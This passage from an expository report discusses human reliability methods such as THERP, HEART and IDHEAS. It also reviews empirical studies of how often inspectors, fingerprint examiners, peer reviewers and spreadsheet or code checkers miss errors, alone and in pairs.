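Swain and Guttmann called the weights interim values. They had tried a logarithmic scale, but it gave joint probabilities they considered far too low. They had also tried weights of roughly 25, 50 and 75%, but found the step from zero to low dependence too big. For two tasks that each fail 1% of the time, that step would make joint failure about 26 times as likely. They settled on 5, 15 and 50% because these gave believable results for the tasks they knew, and rounded the middle weight to one-seventh in the equation. They said real data, where available, should replace the model.

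More than 40 years later, assessors still use the same equations. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the weights never had a documented technical basis, and they propose a way to estimate them. Suppose the first action fails in w trials and both actions fail in m of those. The observed conditional failure rate is m/w. If a is the weight on 1, as a percentage, THERP's equations all take the form

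m/w = (a + (100 − a)k)/100

and solving for a gives

a = 100(m − wk)/(w(1 − k)).

In the example with two checkers, 55 joint misses out of 100 give a = 100 × (55 − 10)/(100 × 0.9) = 50, which is high dependence. If the result is negative, Yang and Park set it to zero. The formula needs only counts and a value for k, so it also works for pairs of people reading the same mammograms.

Yang and Park tried it on students who started up a simulated reactor. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. Their eight example pairs of actions gave weights between 20 and 100%, all above THERP's value for moderate dependence. In the two pairs with a weight of 100%, both actions used the same part of the display and the same page of the procedure.

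The dataset is too small to replace the old weights. Each of the eight estimates is based on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures. One of the two 100% estimates comes from a single student who failed at both actions. The calculation also mixes slightly different groups of trials. For one pair, Yang and Park list 15 trials and a 25% failure rate for the first action, which would mean 3.75 failures.

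The choice of k may matter even more. Yang and Park could not measure k, the rate at which students would fail at an action without dependence, so they assumed 0.001, a standard value from another HRA method. But the students failed at the first action in these pairs 6 to 33% of the time. If k for the second action were actually 0.20, the pair with the lowest estimate would show no dependence. Differences in ability could also produce joint failures, since a weak student is more likely to fail at both actions even if neither affects the other.

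Yang and Park also looked for conditions that predict dependence. Estimated dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different parts of the display and, unexpectedly, 28 points higher when they involved different kinds of thinking. They suggest the increase arose because diagnosing a problem and then acting on it may be one continuous task. The six conditions they tested accounted for 37% of the variation. They describe these findings as preliminary, and the findings concern one person doing two things in a row rather than one person checking another.

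### Later methods

THERP takes a lot of work, and it suits step-by-step procedures better than diagnosis or decisions. Later methods are quicker to use or are designed to represent thinking more fully.

The British engineer Jeremy Williams introduced the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in the 1980s. The assessor matches the whole task to one of a few general types, rather than building it up from many small steps. A routine, well-practised task that takes little skill has a basic error probability of 0.02. The assessor then picks from a list of conditions that make errors more likely, each with a maximum multiplier, and judges what proportion of each condition's full effect applies. For each condition, the assessor multiplies the basic probability by (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1. A shortage of time has a maximum multiplier of 11, so at one-fifth of its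 full effect it multiplies the probability by 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3, from 0.02 to 0.06. A lack of independent checking is also on the list, with a maximum multiplier of 3. HEART can therefore include the effect of a missing checker without a separate estimate of how often a checker would fail.

NRC's SPAR-H method, published in 2005, is simpler still. It starts from an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action, which the assessor multiplies by ratings for eight performance shaping factors. When three or more factors are unfavourable, a correction keeps the probability below 1. For instance, if the combined multiplier for a diagnosis is 50, the corrected result is 0.34 instead of 0.50. According to guidance for SPAR-H users, the assessor then accounts for dependence and applies a minimum value. The dependence step uses THERP's equations, so SPAR-H also relies on their untested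 weights.

In Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), from 1998, the assessor first rates nine working conditions, including the time available, the quality of procedures and how well the crew works together. The assessor uses these ratings to judge how much control people are likely to have over what they do. There are four levels of control, from "strategic" at best to "scrambled" at worst, and each has a range of failure probabilities. The range for the second-best level, "tactical", is 0.001 to 0.1. Such a wide range reflects the uncertainty, but an assessor can't use it to tell whether a second checker is worth having.

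NRC's newest family of methods is the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), which its staff developed after the agency's commissioners asked in 2006 for a single method or set of methods. IDHEAS divides failures into five kinds: failing to detect something, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the action, or coordinate with other teams. NRC has also collected human error data for it from plant operations, simulators and experiments, along with expert judgements.

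It differs from THERP mainly in how it treats dependence. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, ask how the first failure changes the situation for the second person. The first failure may leave less time, give both people the same wrong idea of what is happening, or use up staff and tools that the second task needs. The assessor first looks for links between the two tasks, such as the same people, place or procedure. If there are any, a quick screening gives a rough answer, and a detailed analysis recalculates the probability that the second person fails under the changed conditions.

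In the screening step, Kichline and colleagues combine the second task's own failure probability with an extra probability for each way dependence could arise. With a basic miss rate of 0.10 and a single extra probability of 0.05, the result is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145, the same value THERP gives for low dependence. IDHEAS adds a stated reason for the number. A label of "high dependence" gives an organisation little to act on, but if it knows that its second checker misses errors because both people rely on the same faulty procedure, it can rewrite the procedure.

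### Predictions compared with results

In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested THERP, HEART and a third method used in the British nuclear industry. They asked 30 assessors to estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks whose real error rates the researchers knew. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the real value, and 38% were within a factor of 3. That may be accurate enough to find the main risks in a plant, where probabilities range over many powers of ten. It is not much use for a checker who misses 10% of errors, because a factor of 10 either way covers everything from 1% to 100%.

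A larger test, the International HRA Empirical Study, took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. About a dozen teams, most using different methods, predicted how licensed crews would cope with simulated accidents, and the organisers compared the predictions with what the crews did. The teams were reasonably good at telling easy tasks from hard ones, but their probabilities for the same task often differed by a factor of 10 and sometimes 100. Several teams also underestimated the hardest tasks. In a complicated version of a steam generator tube rupture, half of the 14 crews took too long to isolate the damaged steam generator.

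Even 14 crews are too few to check small probabilities. If none of them fails at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. The study could therefore show that predictions for difficult tasks were much too low, but it could not confirm a prediction of 1 in 1,000 for an easy task.

Most methods had only one team, so it was hard to tell whether the differences came from the methods or the teams. A follow-up study at a US plant's training simulator gave the same method to more than one team. Their estimates still differed, largely because the teams had different ideas of what the crew would find difficult. An organisation that commissions an HRA of its review process can therefore expect the estimate to depend on which team produces it, and a second team's estimate would show by how much.

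The estimate also depends on how finely the assessor divides the task. Ten steps that each have a 0.3% chance of error give a total chance of about 3% if the steps are independent, but an assessor who treats the same job as a single action in SPAR-H would start from 0.1%. Finer detail can also lower an estimate. Swain and Guttmann's first version of the calibration example did not separate small errors from large ones, and it gave an estimate of 0.1%, twice that of their more detailed tree. No level of detail is right by definition, so estimates for two review processes are comparable only if the assessor has broken both down in the same way.

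### Whether error probabilities mean anything

Some critics think better data would not solve the problem. They argue that an error probability treats a person like a valve with a fixed failure rate, when people constantly adapt and the same habits produce both success and failure. Hollnagel came to hold this view and later called his own method, CREAM, obsolete because it looks at how actions fail instead of how performance varies. The researcher Brian Wynne makes a related objection in a 1991 article by Sharon Beder, which is included in Boring and Gertman's course. He argues that talk of "human error" after an accident suggests a drastic departure from normal practice, when normal practice itself involves continually working out new rules.

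Defenders can reply that leaving human error out of a risk assessment means assuming that people never fail, which is worse than a rough estimate. Performance shaping factors also let an assessor account for circumstances, though imperfectly. Swain and Guttmann never claimed much precision. They said their probabilities should be good enough to compare different arrangements of equipment and procedures within a plant, and to make rough comparisons between plants.

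The defence is convincing for many engineering decisions, because an error that affects two options equally will not change which one looks better. It is less convincing for review layers, because comparing two checkers who work side by side with two who work separately depends almost entirely on the level of dependence in each case. If the true weight for the separated pair is 30% rather than 5%, separating them would reduce the escapes in the example from 55 to 37 rather than to 14.5, and might no longer be worth the extra cost. Finding the right weight requires data on what both checkers missed.

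## Tests on parts, tubes and fingerprints with known answers

Data on what inspectors and their checkers miss come from tests on machine parts, aircraft, steam generator tubes and fingerprints, in which researchers knew most of the answers.

### How much inspectors find and how far they differ

Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories tested 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons programme and reported the results in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015). The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the acceptable ones. In the standard model of signal detection, these rates mean that defective and acceptable parts were about 1.4 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.6 for the radiologists in the 1959 X-ray study. The inspectors' detection rate was higher than the radiologists'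 70% because they used a much lower threshold. If 5% of the parts on a production line were defective, nearly nine out of ten parts rejected at these rates would be good.

*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) presents preliminary results from a test in which inspectors checked small foil tabs for eight kinds of defect, such as tears, creases and fingerprints. The inspectors trained until they reached 90% accuracy, then spent about a minute on each tab. Their accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the kind of defect. Average accuracy can therefore look respectable even when inspectors nearly always get one kind of defect wrong.

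Inspectors also differ greatly from each other. The US aviation regulator's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (FAA, 1996) describes a test of 12 experienced inspectors from four airlines. Each spent two days inspecting a retired Boeing 737 and a set of panels that imitated its riveted seams. The panels had 117 cracks long enough to see. Each inspector found between 22 and 77 of them and raised between 2 and 40 false alarms at 382 sound sites.

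Researchers used video to measure search and decision separately. They counted a search as successful if the inspector paused at a rivet and moved the flashlight for a better view. By this measure, the 11 inspectors with usable video located only 44 to 69% of the defective rivets. Seven of them correctly judged more than 80% of the defective rivets they had located. The inspector who found only 22 cracks had an ordinary search rate but correctly judged fewer than half of the defects located.

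On the aircraft, this inspector tied for first, finding 34 of 64 flaws. The inspector who found the most cracks on the panels came last, with 10. The FAA suggests that the panel cracks did not look as the first inspector expected. An organisation that chooses its reviewers by testing them on one kind of defect may therefore choose the wrong people to find another.

Finding one defect could also distract inspectors from others. All 12 reported a frame that had cracked through, but only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches above it. Some may have left it out deliberately, since one inspector remarked that the whole frame would need repair anyway. Another inspector fetched a magnifying glass to look for a crack known from past experience, and was so intent on finding it that they missed a 1.5-inch crack three inches away.

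### Real cracks that analysts dismissed

In Argonne's steam generator exercise, resolution analysts sometimes discarded cracks that their colleagues had already found. Eleven teams read the same recordings, which researchers also used to test software. Detection depended on where a crack was, and the table gives approximate results for cracks extending 60% of the way through the tube wall. Support plates hold the tubes in position, free spans are the stretches between supports, and the tube sheet is the thick plate that holds the tube ends.

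| Crack | Probe | Cracks detected | False calls in that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer surface, free span | Fast | 85% | 0.1% |
| Outer surface, support plate | Fast | 70% | 2% |
| Inner surface, support plate | Fast | 95% | 44% in dents |
| Inner surface, tube sheet | Rotating | 75% | 6% |

The 95% figure is misleading, because most of those cracks were in dents, and analysts also reported flaws in 44% of the dents that had no crack. The teams did better on the most serious cracks, detecting more than 95% of those in free spans and at support plates that were severe enough to make a tube leak or burst at three times its normal pressure difference.

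NRC traced the decisions on three difficult cracks at support plates, which gave 33 cases across the 11 teams. The crack was missing from the final report on the fast-probe data in 16 cases. In 13 of these, the primary or secondary analyst had reported it and the resolution analysts dismissed it. In the other three, nobody had reported it. The resolution analysts were also right in four cases where at least one of the first two analysts was wrong. If the teams had kept every crack report from either of the first two analysts, they would have missed between three and seven of the 33, but they would also have kept more false alarms.

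These three cracks were examples of strong disagreement, so resolution probably accounts for a smaller share of misses overall. But one of them went 99% of the way through the wall, and resolution analysts on six teams overruled a correct report of it. NRC suggests limiting resolution analysts' influence on signals of this kind.

Additional probe data caused a similar problem in dented areas. A dent can produce a signal in the fast probe large enough to hide a crack, and the signal's size doesn't indicate the crack's depth. Analysts are therefore especially cautious with dents and base their decision on data from the rotating probe. In the exercise, these data made it easy to clear dents that had no crack, but some teams also used them to dismiss real cracks they had reported earlier. Most of these cracks extended less than about halfway through the wall.

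One reason is that analysts often made the first report out of caution about the dent, before they had recognised a crack. The rotating probe is better at characterising a defect but can be worse at detecting one, especially a shallow, short or tight crack. The crack that went 99% of the way through the wall, which was not in a dent, gave 4.5 to 8 volts on the fast probe but only about 0.2 on the rotating one. (NRC's report is inconsistent on whether all the teams or only some missed it in the rotating-probe data.) Clearing a tube whenever the second probe shows nothing means requiring both probes to flag a crack.

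The second probe, which rotates, was usually reliable. For deep cracks at support plates that had given strong signals on the fast probe, teams made the correct call from the rotating-probe data 98% of the time. A better rule might be to let teams use those data to rule out a suspected crack only where tests have shown that the rotating probe would detect such a crack.

Teams missed other flaws without any dispute. All 11 missed a patch of wear that went almost halfway through a tube wall because its signal was barely visible. Analysts also passed over signals that did not match their idea of a flaw, or concentrated on a small part of a very long one. Some teams missed flaws with clear signals. NRC suspected fatigue but could not check because nobody had recorded when analysts read each signal.

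### What a second reader would catch

Fingerprint studies provide better data on overlapping errors. Examiners compare a latent print, such as a mark left at a crime scene, with a print from a known person. They can identify the two as coming from the same finger, exclude a match, call the comparison inconclusive or reject the latent print as too poor to use. Excluding a true match is a miss, and identifying the wrong person is a false alarm. An FBI committee recommended testing examiners after the bureau wrongly linked the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield to the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

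In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of fingerprints each. The examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of matching pairs but wrongly identified only six non-matching pairs (0.1%) as matches. No two examiners made the same wrong identification, so a second examiner working blind would probably have caught all six.

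Wrong exclusions overlapped more. Ulery and colleagues estimate that two examiners would both exclude 0.85% of matching pairs, compared with 0.56% if their errors were independent. A second examiner would therefore repeat about 11% of the first one's wrong exclusions and disagree with the rest. On THERP's scale, that is a weight of about 4%, close to low dependence. But a second examiner would have helped little with one pair that included a badly distorted print. Of 18 examiners, 15 wrongly excluded the pair and none identified it.

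The aircraft inspectors' misses overlapped more than this. FAA lists how many inspectors found each of the 64 flaws on the Boeing 737. On average, an inspector missed 59% of the flaws they had a chance to find. Two inspectors would both miss 35% of the flaws if their misses were independent, but the counts imply that both miss 41%. This corresponds to a THERP weight of about 22%, between moderate and high dependence. The true overlap may be higher, because most of the list consists of cracks that at least one inspector found, which excludes any that everyone missed.

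A second fingerprint examiner can catch wrong exclusions, which are more common than wrong identifications, but only if asked to check for them. Professional guidelines required verification of identifications but made it optional for exclusions, and many laboratories skipped it because there were so many exclusions.

Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, compared fingerprint examinations with and without verification. Verification reduced wrong identifications from 3.0% to zero and wrong exclusions from 7.5% to 2.9%. The drop in wrong exclusions is about 60%, less than the nearly 90% that Ulery and colleagues' estimate implies, although it is based on only 532 verified decisions. When the researchers introduced biasing conditions, examiners reproduced 73% of correct identifications, down from 94%.

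Newer studies also found that wrong exclusions were more common than wrong identifications. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners on pairs from the FBI's current fingerprint database. The examiners wrongly identified 0.2% of non-matching pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2% of matching ones. Again, no examiner repeated another's wrong identification, but different examiners reproduced 15% of the wrong exclusions. A palm print study of 226 examiners, summarised in the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022*, found rates of 0.7% for wrong identifications and 9.5% for wrong exclusions.

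Rechecking only the cases the first inspector was unsure about takes less work than rechecking everything. See tested this at Sandia by having inspectors re-examine 40 tabs that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. Early results looked promising, but the final analysis showed that the approach was neither effective nor efficient. This method never rechecks confident mistakes, and it sends the second inspector the cases most likely to be hard for everyone. Fingerprint examiners' doubts were also an imperfect guide, as those who made the six wrong identifications rated only two of the comparisons as difficult.

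### Why people miss rare defects

Inspectors find a smaller share of defects when defects are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

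Further experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 found that rarity mainly shifts people's threshold for reporting a target. People who seldom see a target become more willing to answer "no", so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Forcing them to slow down did not solve the problem. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued the same year that many of the misses came from hasty keypresses, because most disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But when Wolfe's group tried this with more realistic baggage images, many misses remained. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked better, and helped people keep a suitable threshold when targets became rare again.

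The effect also occurs in experts. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work, where fewer than 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same 100 cases as a set in a test session. An earlier laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues had found no significant effect when prevalence ranged from 2% to 28%. But it measured how well readers could tell normal from abnormal images at any threshold, so it would not have detected a shift in the threshold alone.

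This affects the choice between sequential and parallel review. In the first section's example, 5% of the items were defective, but only 15 of the 946 items the analyst did not flag were defective. A reviewer who re-read only those 946 items would face a prevalence of 1.6% and might miss more defects as a result. A second analyst who read all 1,000 items blind would still face a prevalence of 5%.

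### Decline over a long watch

Attention can also fade during a session, whatever the prevalence. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because radar operators on long watches were missing submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28% in each half-hour after that.

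In the laboratory, people's performance stayed steady when they took half-hour breaks between half-hour watches, and also when they were told whether they had caught each signal. Breaks are practical, and See observed inspectors at a weapons plant taking them to keep up their performance. Immediate feedback is much harder to provide in real inspection, where nobody yet knows the answer.

Part of the decline occurs because people come to expect fewer signals and raise their threshold for reporting one. But in 1995, See and colleagues analyzed 42 studies and found that the ability to distinguish signals from background also declines in some tasks, especially when events come quickly.

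Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested a change to double reading at breast screening centres in England, where two people read each mammogram. If both read a batch in the same order, they might both be tired when they reach the same women's images, so the researchers had one reader work through the batch backwards. This made no meaningful difference. Among nearly 1.2 million women, readers detected cancer in 0.88% with the change and 0.87% without it. One possible reason is that mammogram readers control their own pace, unlike Mackworth's volunteers, and may not tire in the same way.

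### How tests differ from ordinary work

Defects are usually much more common in tests than in real work, so the low-prevalence effect makes test results too optimistic. In Ulery and colleagues' study, 68% of the pairs examiners received were matches. In Hicklin and colleagues' study, only 20% were, and To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the examiners were not told the proportion. The lower proportion is more realistic for searches of a large database, where most candidates are wrong, but not for comparisons with prints from a suspect whom the police already have good reason to arrest.

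The test material can make a task easier or harder. At Argonne, teams detected machined notches more readily than real cracks of similar depth, so a qualification test that uses notches will overstate performance. Ulery and colleagues chose challenging pairs, which may have raised their error rates. Incentives differ too. NRC points out that analysts in an exercise face no penalty for a few extra false calls, whereas a plant may have to investigate or repair each one.

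Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. In the 2025 fingerprint study, examiners identified only 63% of the matching pairs. They called a third of the pairs inconclusive or unusable, and those answers do not count as errors. Some participants leave items unanswered, and if they skip the hardest ones, the published error rate will be too low. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* addresses this problem. When errors are rare, a single participant can distort the rate. One examiner made most of the wrong identifications in the 2025 study.

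People may work differently when they know they are being tested. One crime laboratory avoided this by mixing test prints into normal casework without telling examiners which they were. CSAFE (2025), a US forensic statistics centre, reports that the examiners made no wrong identifications and only two wrong exclusions when the database search offered the right candidate, but that the search put the correct source in its top ten only 41.7% of the time. Tests that give examiners ready-made pairs of prints don't measure these search misses, and a second examiner working from the same list of candidates could not correct them.

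## Tests with errors planted in manuscripts, spreadsheets and code

Much of the work that organisations review is analysis, such as a research paper, a financial model or a program. Reading it closely does not reveal every error, because some errors show only when the reader works out what the analysis should have contained. Researchers have tested reviewers of such work mainly by planting errors in it.

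### Journal reviewers

Scientific journals usually ask two or three researchers in the field to review a paper before publishing it. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a manuscript about an invented trial of a migraine treatment, with 10 major and 13 minor errors planted in it. The 203 reviewers who replied found about a third of the major errors. Two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

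*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) describes a similar test at a general medical journal. The researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted, and the 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this average. However, reviewers who did not know the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection.

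The largest test involved 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, sent each reviewer up to three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. If one reviewer finds 29% of the errors, as in the first paper, two chosen at random will together find about half if all the errors are equally hard to find (1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.50), and fewer if some are harder than others.

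The error reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

Training reviewers helped a little. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers a one-day workshop and others a package to study at home. On the next paper, these groups found 3.0 and 3.1 major errors, while untrained reviewers found 2.1. On the last paper, about six months later, the gap had narrowed to 0.5 to 0.7 errors and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 summary by a network that reviews medical evidence, gives averages of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7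 without. These averages come from a single trial and closely match the results for that last paper, so they are probably not independent evidence. Trained reviewers still missed nearly two-thirds of the major errors.

These figures may understate how many errors the reviewers could have found. Schroter and colleagues point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. That is reasonable for a journal that only has to decide whether to publish. An organisation that intends to correct a report and use it needs a complete list of errors, and should tell its reviewers so.

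### Spreadsheets

People who check spreadsheets do better than journal reviewers but still miss many errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people building spreadsheets in laboratory studies make errors in about 3.9% of cells. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people looking for errors found an average of 60% of them.

In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) studied how people search for errors by recording every cell that 13 professionals and 34 accounting students selected while correcting a workbook with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. The number of cells people inspected accounted for 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected, which suggests that they missed many errors because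 they never inspected the cells containing them.

Reviewers who opened a cell containing an error did not always correct it. One formula tested whether spending was over 7,000, although a note on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Nearly all the professionals looked at this formula exactly twice, but only 38% of them corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Another formula used a figure from the wrong cell on a different sheet. Of the professionals, 38% corrected it, while 46% realised it was wrong but replaced it with another wrong formula. Organisations that let reviewers edit the work therefore need to check the corrections too.

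Reviewers also ignore errors they consider unimportant. The professionals corrected only 17% of clerical errors, such as misspellings, and the students 11%. In an earlier experiment with a very similar workbook, students who had been told there might be clerical errors found 66% of them.

### What each extra reader adds

Software companies have long assumed that code needs more than one reviewer. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM published a code inspection method that many companies adopted. The programmer who wrote the code first explains it to a small team. Each member then studies it alone, and the team meets to collect the defects, which the programmer fixes. The team covers no more than 100 to 200 lines an hour, because people find fewer errors when they go faster. Each meeting lasts at most about two hours.

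According to Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, one round of such an inspection usually finds 60 to 80% of all errors. They estimate that a single inspector finds 40 to 60%, while Panko's 2016 review estimates 20 to 40%.

Three tests allow a comparison between one reader and three. In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students inspected a spreadsheet alone and then met in groups of three. Bishop and McDaid pooled their students' results to calculate what every possible trio would have corrected, without holding meetings. Johnson and Tjahjono's test, which Panko describes in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), used program code. The last column of the table shows what three readers would have found if their misses had been independent.

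| Material | One reader | Three readers | Three independent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet with 8 planted errors | 63% | 83% | 95% |
| Workbook with 42 planted errors | 58% | 81% | 93% |
| Program code | 23% | 44% | 54% |

In the first test, three readers together missed 17% of the errors, more than three times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates. On average, the second and third readers each found only about a third of the errors that earlier readers had missed. THERP's equation for high dependence gives almost exactly the same overall miss rate (0.37 × 0.685 × 0.685 ≈ 0.17), although the students had worked alone. The overlap in what they missed must have come mostly from some errors being harder to find than others. In the second test, part of the overlap came from clerical errors that hardly any student bothered to correct.

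The meetings contributed little. Panko's groups never found an error that no member had already found alone, and one group lost an error that a member had found. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) report industry estimates that 5 to 25% of defects are first found in the meeting. They add that, in a controlled experiment with graduate students, the defects lost in meetings cancelled out those gained. An organisation could save time by having someone merge the readers' lists instead of holding a meeting, as long as that person does not discard correct findings.

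Porter and colleagues also tested team size on real work. For 18 months, professional developers at Lucent Technologies inspected new code for a compiler for programmers of a telephone switching system. The researchers randomly chose how to arrange each inspection. A piece of code went to one, two or four reviewers, and some pieces went to two separate teams. In some of the two-team inspections, the code's author had to repair the first team's findings before the second team started. None of these choices significantly changed how many defects the inspections found, but some combinations took much longer.

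Extra reviewers may still help, because the study covered only 88 inspections, divided among seven arrangements, and nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The researchers therefore compared defects found per thousand lines, which also depends on how faulty each piece of code was to begin with. They noticed that reviewers often found completely different defects, so larger teams should have found more unless each member found fewer. In a later analysis, the arrangement accounted for only about 2% of the variation in defects found, while the size and function of the code and the presence of two particular reviewers together accounted for about half. Choosing the right reviewer may therefore have mattered more at this company than adding another.

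A second reader adds much more when people screen studies for a systematic review, a summary of all the research on a question. Screeners read the abstracts of thousands of papers and decide which ones might be relevant. In a 2020 trial by Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues, 280 volunteers screened 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. A single screener missed 13% of the relevant studies. Two screeners, either of whom could keep a study, missed about 2.5%, slightly more than the 1.8% expected if their errors were independent. The second screener caught about four-fifths of the studies the first had missed, but adding one also raised the share of irrelevant abstracts that went on to the next stage from 21% to 31%.

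An earlier study by Phil Edwards and colleagues, published in 2002, found that a single screener missed 8% of relevant reports on average. Both rates are far lower than those for manuscripts or spreadsheets. Screeners have the advantage of answering the same explicit question about every abstract, whereas someone checking a spreadsheet has to decide where to look and what counts as an error. That may also be why different screeners' misses overlap less, since many are probably momentary slips.

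### Missing material

Reviewers find it hardest to notice omissions that nothing in the document points to. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives rough detection rates of 85 to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40 to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for errors in the overall model, including omissions.

Reviewers do detect some omissions, so the figure of zero does not apply to omissions in general. In 2004 Warren Anderson asked 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience to look for 15 planted errors, and Aurigemma and Panko reproduce the results. The participants found 37% of the errors on average. The error they detected most often was a formula that left out a variable, which 58% noticed. Only 15% noticed a number stored as text, and 6% an error in a lookup formula. The incomplete formula was visible on the sheet, so anyone who worked out what it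 should calculate could see that something was missing.

Some omissions leave no trace in the spreadsheet. Panko's 2016 review describes an experiment in which students estimated the cost of building walls. The instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days. Omissions made up 53% of the students' errors, and in nearly all of these the student left out the number of workers, days or hours. A formula that multiplies a wage by 24 hours looks sensible to a reviewer who does not know that there are two workers. To catch this error, the reviewer needs the original instructions as well as the spreadsheet.

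Reviewers can also work from a list of what a report should contain. Early-career researchers checked published trials with an online tool that covered eight such items and whether the main outcome had changed. They recognised 84% of the inadequately reported items, compared with 19% for the journals' usual reviewers. They also wrongly criticised 37% of the adequate items, compared with 20%, but greater readiness to criticise alone cannot explain their advantage. The usual reviewers were about as likely to criticise an adequate item as an inadequate one, so on this measure they did no better than chance. However, they were writing ordinary reports and may have noticed gaps that they did not think worth mentioning.

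A list cannot prompt anyone to look for an omission that its writers did not foresee. None of these tests included the same fault both as an omission and as a wrong statement, so they cannot show how much harder omissions are to find when everything else is equal.

### Planted and natural errors

People who plant errors tend to choose ones that are simple to define. Aurigemma and Panko avoided this problem by using 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors of their own. Other students, who each inspected one spreadsheet, found 56% of the errors, close to the usual rate for planted ones. They found 48% of the errors in planning and 69% of the errors in carrying out a correct plan. Only 16 errors were of the second kind, so this difference could be due to chance.

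Software did far worse on the natural errors in Aurigemma and Panko's spreadsheets than on planted ones. For *Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (2010), Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a company's spreadsheet, and the best program dealt successfully with 84% of them. The programs did worst on omissions. When five students ran two programs on Aurigemma and Panko's spreadsheets, they recorded a useful warning in only 5 of 970 opportunities. At least 80% of the natural errors had come from a wrong plan, and a cell can contain the wrong calculation without having any unusual feature that a program would flag.

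This result may understate how well the software works, because the students did not use its maps of how a spreadsheet fits together. Powell, Baker and Lawson used such maps on 50 working business spreadsheets, and automated tools detected about 80% of the errors they found. But they spent an average of only 3.25 hours per spreadsheet and did not know how many errors both they and the tools had missed.

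Natural errors in a published paper were much harder for readers to find. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 people to look for contradictions in the tables and figures of a stem cell study. The paper contained at least 39, including percentages that were impossible for the number of patients and patients recorded as attending check-ups after they had died. Readers found 4.7% of the contradictions on average, and 62% found none. Most readers (82%) missed even the most obvious one, and nobody noticed that the results implied a negative score for one patient on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

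Half of Cole's readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent 20 minutes on the paper. Only 30% said they had looked for contradictions in both of the main tables. The gap between their results and the 29 to 33% that *BMJ* reviewers found therefore does not mean that natural errors are six times harder to see. Still, readers who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes found only 11.5%.

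Tests with natural errors can also make reviewers look better than they are, because researchers can only count the errors that someone has found. Cole and colleagues knew of 37 contradictions after a long analysis, and their readers found two more. Planted errors avoid this problem, but if they are easier to find than real ones, an organisation that uses them to estimate how many errors remain will underestimate the number.

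## Experiments on what changes a checker's effort and attention

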